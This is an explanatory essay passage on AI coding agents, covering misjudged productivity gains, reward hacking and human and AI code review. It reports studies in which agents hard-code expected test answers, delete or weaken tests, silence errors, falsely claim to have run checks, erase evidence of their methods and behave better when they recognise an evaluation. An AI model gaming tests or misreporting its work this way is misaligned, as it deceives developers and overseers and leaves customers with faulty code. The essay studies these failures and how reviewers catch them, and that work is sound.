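After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. Chen and Stratton measured finished software by counting the tasks and larger projects that firms marked as complete. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases could be due to chance, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The tasks did not seem to get bigger either. Much of the extra code got held up in review, where it took longer to check and more often needed changes.

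According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that developers who used AI increased their coding activity by up to 180 percent, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. More apps appeared in the popular app stores, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

So a developer could be right that she is writing code much faster and still be wrong about how much more her company is producing. This error is different from the one in METR's first trial, where people misjudged how much time they had spent or saved. It is also easier to make, since nothing in her daily work would reveal it.

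Her company could be misled too. Suppose it orders its developers to double their output with AI, and the number of pull requests per developer doubles. Some of them may be splitting their work into smaller pull requests, so the company couldn't conclude from the count that customers got twice as much.

Anthropic reports a much larger increase in code than Chen and Stratton found. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to work out what this implies for research output. In this model, if researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time coding and now produce *M* times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of *M*ᵝ. If they used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

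The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with work outside coding and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers with AI may have written nearly twice as many lines for a comparable task. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the estimate drops to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. In Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026, the median answer was 4. Part of the difference could come from AI's help with work other than coding, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains.

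In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

More recent evidence makes it hard to doubt that AI is helping Anthropic a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data and staff interviews to study 11 weeks of work. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still,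 this is a gain for a whole organisation, and Chen and Stratton could barely detect such gains at ordinary firms using mostly older agents.

### Feeling sure of insecure code

People can misjudge the quality of their work with AI as well as its speed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 people several security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting a piece of text. Some could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into wording their requests produced fewer vulnerabilities.

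The effect on the code may depend a lot on the task. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a program in C, and found that AI assistance raised the rate of critical security bugs by no more than about 10 percent. This experiment didn't replicate Perry and colleagues' study, and neither is evidence of how secure an agent's code is in late 2026. Perry and colleagues' result is interesting now because participants became more confident as their code became less secure. An author can't tell from a program working whether a stranger could read the encrypted text, just as a developer can't tell from a billing change looking tidy whether it will charge somebody twice.

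### Why the estimates go wrong

It is hard for a developer to correct a belief about time saved because she doesn't also do the task by hand. If an agent finishes a migration in an hour, she can measure that hour, but she can't check her estimate that the work would have taken her a week. She would be more likely to notice a wrong estimate if she regularly did similar migrations by hand, and developers who rely on agents do fewer of those every month.

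Her expectations can then fill in the missing half. This fits METR's first trial. Experts who had only read about the study made an even larger error than the developers, and the developers' estimates after the work were close to their forecasts before it. Memory may add to the error, since a bug that AI solved in minutes makes a better story than an afternoon of small corrections, but the trial did not test this.

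Developers may also mistake less effort for less time. Some developers in the first trial said that working with AI was less tiring, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. An hour of watching an agent could feel shorter than an hour of writing code. Becker and colleagues list this trade of speed for ease among the explanations with unclear evidence. If this explanation is right, some developers who seem to be wasting time with AI have made a sensible choice but mistaken easier work for faster work. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, although the question was hypothetical.

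People who report a gain may also be answering different questions. The researcher with the website is right about her speed, but a manager would be wrong to take her 3.9 to mean nearly four times as much research. Careful wording can reduce this kind of error, but it can't supply the missing comparison. No study has yet measured how much each of these causes contributes.

It is also unknown whether the gap persists with the agents of 2026. When METR published its survey in May, the only study it knew of that had compared the same people's estimates with a measured effect was its own trial from early 2025. The low answers from METR's staff and the exaggerated ones it could check suggest that some people still overestimate their gains, but they don't show how common this is or how large the average error would be. Agents have improved so much that few developers can now be wrong about whether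 agents save them time, so the remaining errors are probably mostly about how much. A developer who believes she works three times as fast when she really works twice as fast will still promise the billing change too early.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, doesn't settle this either. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone does the same task, participants can't hold back tasks that suit AI best. But everyone also had AI, so the pilot measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one. To measure the perception gap again, METR would need a third group that worked without AI,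 and it has already found that few developers want to be in such a group.

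## When does an apparent success hide a shortcut or a defect?

The developer counts the test migration as a success because every test passed, but the agent had rewritten those tests. If an old test checked that a bill came to exactly $50 and the new version checks only that a bill exists, the new test will pass even when the amount is wrong. The agent probably didn't weaken any tests this way, but the developer would have seen the same passing results if it had.

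A shortcut solution is code that passes a visible check, such as a test, without doing what the developer asked. Researchers usually call this behaviour reward hacking, because agents seem to learn it in training that rewards them for passing checks.

### Two tests and a wrong bill

Suppose the company has two tests for customers who switch plans mid-month. In both, the customer moves from a $30 plan to a $60 plan in a 30-day month. A customer who switches after 10 days should pay $10 for the old plan and $40 for the new one, or $50 in total. A customer who switches after 15 days should pay $15 and $30, or $45. An agent could pass both tests with code that amounts to this:

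> If the customer spent 10 days on the old plan, charge $50.
> If the customer spent 15 days on the old plan, charge $45.
> Otherwise, charge the full price of the new plan.

The developer sees two passes and a message that the feature is finished. In a third test, with a switch after 20 days, the correct charge would be $40, but this code charges $60. Three lines like these are easy to spot on their own, but a reviewer might miss them in a large change.

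An agent can also pass a test by weakening or removing it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant, faced with failing tests, "just casually deleted my test file". Editing a test is sometimes legitimate, though. If a company changes its prices, tests that check the old prices have to change too.

Sometimes the agent silences an error. Suppose some old accounts have no recorded switch date, which makes the billing program crash. If the agent makes the program ignore the error, the nightly run will finish, but those customers will get no bill. The crash was useful because it revealed that data was missing. A search in late 2026 found no measurement of how often agents silence errors, even though busy developers often check only that a program runs.

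Finally, an agent can report that it ran the tests or read the pricing rules when it did neither. The code may still be correct, but the developer does not have the evidence she thinks she has.

An ordinary shortfall differs from hard-coding the expected answers. Suppose the agent writes a real formula but always divides the monthly price by 30. The code passes both tests, but in a 31-day month a customer who switches after 10 days pays $52 instead of about $50.32. A person could easily make the same mistake. The kind of error won't matter to the customer, but it should matter to the developer, because an agent that writes a faulty formula has shown that it can do most of the job, while one that hard-codes the two expected answers has shown almost nothing about whether it can calculate a bill.

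### Why training can strengthen shortcuts

Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that coding models get much of their training by practising on real software projects. The model receives a project from before a bug was fixed, with a description of the bug, and gets a reward if its own fix passes hidden tests. But a change can pass the tests without properly fixing the bug, so the reward can reinforce shortcuts as well as real fixes.

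Suppose a model tries a shortcut in one run out of ten. On a hard problem, suppose its honest attempts pass 5 percent of the time and its shortcuts pass 50 percent. In a hundred runs, honest attempts would produce 4.5 passes on average and shortcuts would produce 5, so shortcuts would account for more than half of the rewards. On an easy problem, where honest attempts pass 90 percent of the time, shortcuts would account for only about 6 percent.

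Gui found that models kept looking for shortcuts even when none could work. Gui gave nine models three attempts each at 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, after removing every trace of the later fixes and blocking internet access. Nearly all the models still searched for the existing fix instead of working it out, mostly on the harder tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, and Gui could not test OpenAI's models. The study recorded searches for shortcuts rather than false successes, and some of the actions it counted, such as listing installed libraries, may have been innocent.

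When an agent fixes a bug by copying an existing repair, its success is poor evidence of how it will do on the next task, especially if that task involves a company's own billing rule, which has no published answer. Copying the repair is still sensible, and developers would often want an agent to look for one.

### What the 2025 tests found

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes shortcuts taken by OpenAI's o3 model. On HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, o3 took shortcuts in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, shortcuts were more than 43 times as common, which implies at least 30 percent of runs. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually took a shortcut in every run. METR suggests that shortcuts may have been more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the scoring code there, though the tasks were also harder and the set-up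 was different.

o3's shortcuts did not seem to come from misunderstanding the task. After it had produced one such plan, METR asked ten times whether the plan matched the user's intentions, and each time it answered no. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. Even so, METR considered the behaviour fairly harmless at the time, because o3 described its shortcuts openly and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It warned that if companies simply penalised the shortcuts they caught, models might learn to take less obvious ones.

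Zhong and colleagues measured shortcuts by altering tests so that they contradicted the written request, for example by requiring a program that recognises prime numbers to classify 7 as not prime. They told the agents to follow the request, so any pass had to involve a shortcut. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems. These figures show how often GPT-5 took a shortcut when it couldn't pass honestly. That situation also occurs in ordinary work, but an honest pass is usually possible there, so the figures don't estimate how often GPT-5 took shortcuts in ordinary work.

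Letting agents try again after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original, possible tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the average shortcut rate on impossible ones from 33 to 38 percent. When GPT-5 could stop and flag a task for a person, its shortcut rate fell from 54 to 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less with the same option.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. Zhong and colleagues' strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. *Reward Hacking* summarizes Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model, and gives rates on another set of impossible coding tasks with and without an instruction not to take shortcuts. The table shows these rates and the percentage of impossible tasks on which each model took a successful shortcut in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

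| Model | Tasks | Looser or no instruction | Stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems | 92 | 1 |
| o3 | Short problems | over 85 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | Software projects | 66 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software projects | 55 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's coding tasks | 45 | 37.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's coding tasks | 37.5 | 20 |

Stricter instructions lowered every rate in the table, but the effect was much smaller on whole projects, which are closer to what developers give agents. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 took more shortcuts with stricter instructions (31.6 percent) than without them (24 percent). Writing "don't cheat" in a request probably helps a little, but a developer still can't assume that a pass is genuine.

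### Rates for newer models

A model's shortcut rate is hard to interpret without knowing the task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts, and the worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took them 13.9 percent of the time. In *SpecBench* (2026), Opus 4.5's rate was 84 percent on KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics processors, and GPT-5.1-Codex's was 70.5 percent. Three models averaged 44.1 percent on ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems. *SpecBench* also found that the gap between the measured score and the real one grew as agents took more steps.

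When successive models take the same test, the newer one usually does better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, on tasks with deliberate loopholes. It used them in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

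The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if Fable 5.2 takes fewer shortcuts when it recognises a test, tests will overstate how well it behaves in a developer's repository. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic audited a sister model, Mythos 5.2, and found signs of such recognition affecting its behaviour in 43 percent of the transcripts. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

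OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, comes closer to measuring ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how two models would have continued them. A monitoring system flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6 percent of tasks for Astra and 19.5 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This category includes shortcuts and exaggerated claims of success, but also many other behaviours, so the share of false successes is presumably lower. More serious flags were rare, at 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

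Some of that improvement may not be real. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. I still think Astra probably takes fewer shortcuts, because it also did better on tests of the models' actions. In one set of extremely hard security problems, Sol attacked a planted loophole 55.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

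### When the report is false

False reports are especially damaging to trust because developers often read the agent's summary instead of its code. OpenAI measured how often its models gave misleading final reports on coding tasks, such as claiming to have completed or checked something they had not. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the instructions it normally uses to discourage them, so the comparison between models is more useful than any single rate.

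Anthropic ran a similar test, in which a model had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June system card that Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was slightly worse at 6 percent, and sometimes described a real bug as a design decision. The difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 may not mean much, since Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model, but the drop from Sonnet 4.6's rate is certainly meaningful.

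The remaining false reports may be harder to recognise. When peralice's automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as shortcuts, the model's descriptions of its solutions were so plausible that peralice first suspected a fault in the grader. The descriptions turned out to be false. Their numbers differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the solution did. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a more blatant case from METR's tests, in which an internal OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software and then added code to erase the evidence of how it reached its answer.

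### Passing the tests but not the maintainers

Code can pass its tests without a shortcut and still not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of tasks from open-source projects, graded automatically by running tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

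The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's.

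Many of the rejections were for code quality problems, such as wordy code or failure to follow the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem. A developer who wants to know whether customers will get correct bills should worry mainly about the serious ones, though untidy code makes the next change harder.

METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, so the figure of one half is probably too pessimistic for current agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models may have seen the tasks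 or their solutions in training.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that a project's tests may be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 tasks, they found only one task where the grader had rejected a valid change.

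Security flaws are one kind of defect that ordinary tests miss. Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, reports that Fable 5 produced working code on 59.8 percent of 200 vulnerability-fixing tasks but secure code on only 19 percent. If all the secure solutions also worked, about two-thirds of the working ones were insecure. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, sells security tools and so has an interest in such results, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

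### A tally that experience doesn't correct

Suppose the developer gives the agent 50 jobs, counts 45 of them as successes, and concludes that it succeeds 90 percent of the time. If 20 percent of those successes are false, only 36 were real, so the true success rate is 72 percent. She expects a failure rate of 10 percent when it is actually 28 percent. In general, if she counts *s* successes in *n* jobs and a share *f* of those successes is false, the true success rate is *s*(1 − *f*)/*n*.

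The 20 percent is an assumption. Most of the measured rates come from older agents or from tasks designed to provoke shortcuts, so they can't be used to set the figure for her work. The true rate could be close to zero for jobs with thorough tests and much higher for billing changes that she only skims.

More experience makes her more confident but not more accurate. With a uniform prior, 45 apparent successes in 50 jobs should make her 90 percent confident that the rate is between about 80 and 95 percent. After 450 in 500, that range narrows to between about 88 and 92 percent. The true rate is still 72 percent, well below both ranges. Customer complaints will correct the count only for the mistakes that customers notice.

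False successes can also lead her to choose the wrong agent. One agent might succeed 80 percent of the time and always report its failures, while another succeeds 70 percent of the time but half of its failures look like successes. The second appears to succeed 85 percent of the time, so she will prefer it.

False successes may also come in runs. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play a series of text games that contained a loophole. Three of the models used the loophole in this set-up, and after using it once, they almost always used it again. If coding agents behave the same way, five successes in one long session are much weaker evidence than they seem. If each success has a 20 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all five are false is only 0.03 percent. That chance rises to 20 percent if the agent takes shortcuts either throughout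 a session or not at all.

People raise their expectations of an AI most when it succeeds at something hard, but hard tasks are also where Gui's models most often went looking for the answer. A developer who remembers an agent's most impressive successes and forgets its routine work may therefore be relying on an unusually high share of false successes.

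## Do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Many teams require a second person to review a pull request before merging it. If the developer's company has this rule, a colleague might notice that the billing change charges some customers for an extra day, depending on how carefully the colleague reads code from an agent that has usually been right. Psychologists were studying this kind of checking long before agents wrote code, mostly for cockpits and control rooms.

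### Checking a machine that is usually right

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that prompted them to act. It gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events and wrong instructions for another 6. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

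Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, although the correct reading was on the screen. Skitka calls the missed events omission errors and the wrong actions commission errors. A code reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a problem left out of the agent's summary, and a commission error by accepting the agent's claim that the tests pass when the test log shows a failure.

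The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82 percent of the time when it was right 94 percent. So people can fail to check a system without thinking too highly of it. The students also did better with the aid than without it, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events compared with 84, because its correct prompts helped more than its mistakes hurt. But that total counts every event equally, whereas one bad billing change could cost more than dozens of good changes save.

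In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Bainbridge adds that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A box that reviewers tick to confirm they have read a change may fail in the same way.

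A code reviewer has some advantages over a plant operator. The code doesn't change while the reviewer reads it, and the reviewer can run it or come back to it tomorrow. But long runs of good work can still make careful reading seem pointless. If one in fifty of an agent's pull requests contains a serious mistake, a reviewer who handles five a day will receive one of these about every two weeks. The other 49 reviews will turn up nothing serious, however carefully the reviewer reads.

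Reviewers are more likely to miss an agent's mistakes when other work competes for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated system for attention. Most code reviewers are in that position because they also have their own code to write.

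### What makes people correct an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested what affects people's willingness to correct an AI. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors in some. They scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

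Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect. The others also had to type in the right one, and they accepted more of the wrong figures. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* presents this as a warning about how teams design review. However, the participants who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent compared with 66 percent. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, right or wrong. That would probably be a bad tradeoff in billing code, because a missed error costs customers money, while an unnecessary question takes only a few minutes.

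Pull requests have the same imbalance. A reviewer can approve with a click, but has to explain an objection and then usually review the code again.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Lee and See cite the opposite result, in which people who scored high on complacency caught more of a system's failures. A team therefore has no firm basis for choosing reviewers by their attitude to AI.

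Two other changes made no meaningful difference: offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants, and varying whether the AI got the first three tables all right or all wrong. Participants who saw three correct figures didn't accept more errors afterwards, which suggests that a few early successes aren't enough to make people careless. But copying a number out of a table is hardly a memorable success, and three tables are a very short run. The experiment didn't test whether people become careless after an agent finishes a week's work in an hour, or after months of sound pull requests.

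The kind of error mattered far more than any of these conditions. Participants caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a distinction in emissions accounting, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly.

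If code review works similarly, the colleague is likely to notice a misspelt variable in the billing change but much less likely to notice that the change breaks a rule in a customer's contract. Paying closer attention wouldn't help much if the colleague has never seen the contract.

### What developers accept

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 people to review a set of code changes. The review included a suggested revision, a small replacement for some of the code that a reviewer on GitHub can accept with one click. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code. The revisions were labeled as written by either a person or an AI, and only some were correct.

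Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The authorship label had no statistically supported effect, and complexity did not clearly matter more with one label than with the other. So reviewers may accept an agent's mistakes, much as they accept a colleague's, because the code is hard to follow. Agents also tend to fail more on harder work, so review may be least reliable where agents are most likely to make mistakes.

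Labels may still matter in some cases, even though this one had no effect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two smaller studies that did find effects. In one, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept pull requests labelled as a machine's work, though the machine was a repair tool from before language models. In the other, 28 students put more effort into some kinds of checking, and did better on some measures, when they knew that a language model had written the code they were repairing.

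Reviewers also look where someone tells them to look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. They started some programs without an existing review, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem and that they believed an AI had written.

Developers kept 89 percent of the problems GPT-4 reported. They commented mostly on the parts of the program that the automated review had mentioned, while developers working alone spread their comments much more widely. With GPT-4's help, developers found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also saved no time, even with the complete list of problems, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

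GPT-4 was a far weaker reviewer than current models, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many problems an AI would find today. The effect on people's attention is more likely to still hold. An agent's summary of its own pull request could have the same effect. If it describes the new price calculation in detail and doesn't mention refunds, the colleague may check the calculation and never open the refund code.

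### Seven months of approvals

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become less careful as they get used to agents. They selected the 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, which gave them 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. On GitHub, a reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

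| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. About half the reviewers approved more often, 28 percent approved less often, and the rest didn't change. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That includes waiting time, so it doesn't show that people spent longer reading.

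Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for people's, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues collected reviews of human pull requests from the same projects and found 728 people who had reviewed both agents' and humans' work. In January, reviewers approved 31 percent of the time for agents and 38 percent for people. By June, the human rate had fallen to 29 percent, about 10 points below the rate for agents.

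Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is "reflexive habituation under growing workload", meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their main reason is that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely.

But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read the code. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong has little to write. If agents had started to make fewer mistakes, careful reviewers would also have approved more changes and left fewer comments.

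The approval rate is ambiguous too, because it counts reviews instead of pull requests. If a reviewer comments twice on a pull request and then approves it, one of the three reviews is an approval, a rate of 33 percent. If the agent gets the next change right after one comment, the rate for that change is 50 percent. The rate is higher even though the reviewer accepted both changes and may have read them equally carefully.

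### Better agents or better requests

All the agents received updates during 2025, so some of the increase in approvals could be a sensible response to better code. Yu and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing the effect of the date with the effect of each reviewer's experience. They found that approval rose with experience for 65 percent of reviewers but with the date for only 46 percent, about what we'd expect if the date made no difference. If better agents fully explained the increase, the date should have mattered more.

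Experience can also improve the code that reviewers see. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) that for 40 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the work. That developer can learn which jobs the agent does well and how to describe them. Over seven months, the developer would make better requests of the agent, get better code and approve more of it. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, the rise in approvals would look like an effect of experience.

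The typical size of the agents' pull requests barely changed during the study, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the work didn't get easier. Size is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a name change in a thousand places can be easier to check than a two-line change to a refund rule.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, some of the same researchers (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined what the comments said. They expected comments to become vaguer as reviewers lost interest, but found little change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the average length was about 17.5 words at both the start and end of the period, and each comment was about as likely to refer to specific code or suggest an improvement. Reviewers could have been reading carefully and finding fewer problems, or they could have been skimming some pull requests and reading the rest as carefully as before.

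Agarwal and colleagues also found a trend in the opposite direction. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14 percent, roughly the same as for human pull requests. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measured whether anybody reviewed the code and the other measured how reviewers behaved, and they cover mostly different months. Perhaps projects have begun to insist on reviews while the reviews themselves have become lighter.

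Agarwal and colleagues warn that reasonable changes to the method can reverse such trends. Agent code got more independent review than human code when they counted the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer, but less when they treated that developer as the author.

Fewer mistakes may be getting through even if reviewers have become less careful. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's pull requests are faulty, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those and approve all the good ones. About 5 percent of merged changes are then faulty. Now suppose the agent improves and reviewers catch only 40 percent of faulty pull requests. If the agent's fault rate has halved to 10 percent, about 6 percent of merged changes are faulty, slightly more than before the agent improved. If its fault rate has dropped to 5 percent, about 3 percent of merged changes are faulty.

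Approvals rise in both cases, from 84 percent of pull requests to 96 or 98 percent, so developers can't tell from the approval rate which case their project is in. They would have to count the faults found later in merged code, which Yu and colleagues did not measure. Their study gives convincing evidence that reviewers changed how they treated agents' work, but much weaker evidence that reviewers became careless.

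### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe something close to the opposite of habituation. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human and AI pull requests. In the results, published in October 2026, 64.9 percent reported lower initial trust in AI pull requests, and 61.1 percent said they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained after a review, 19.4 percent would block a human pull request and 43.9 percent would block an AI one.

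Reviewers also described checking AI pull requests differently from human ones. For AI pull requests, 55.2 percent said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence for approval, compared with 28.5 percent for human ones. They relied less on test coverage when the code came from an AI, and some said they would rewrite part of the difficult logic to see whether they got the same answer. This is sensible when the same agent wrote both the code and its tests, because it may have misunderstood the request the same way both times.

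Few of them seem to reject AI code on principle. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same survey, reports that willingness to review an AI pull request depended on conditions such as a limited scope, a clear reason for the change and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterward.

The survey is partly consistent with the approval data, because reviewers can start with less trust in agents and gain it over time. In January 2025, they approved agents' work less often than people's, as the survey would suggest. The two studies also covered different people. Yu and colleagues selected frequent reviewers of agent code on public projects, who may like agents more than most developers do, while Rahman and colleagues surveyed a broader group more than a year later.

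Another part is probably the difference between how people intend to review and how they review when they are busy. A survey respondent thinks about one pull request with no deadline, while a reviewer may have nine more waiting. This gap can be wide. Skitka's students thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Singh and colleagues' result also suggests this gap. If reviewers demanded as much extra evidence from AI as they say they do, the label should have made a clearer difference to what they accepted, although judging one small revision differs from approving a whole pull request.

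Reviewers might also sincerely require more evidence and still approve more, because agents are good at producing what looks like evidence. An agent can add twenty tests and a page of explanation to a pull request in a few minutes. A reviewer who asks for tests of a billing change will get them, but if the agent has misread the pricing rule, the tests will contain the same mistake and pass.

Some evidence suggests that people put more work into reviewing AI code. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked more closely or that the code needed more corrections.

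### Asking another AI

Agents now write code faster than people can read it, so some teams have a second AI review each change. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested how well this works with three Anthropic models from November 2026. They used 90 changes that agents had written to fix problems in Django, a popular web framework. All 90 passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

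The reviewers were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5. Each could read the project, run commands and write its own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix. Each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

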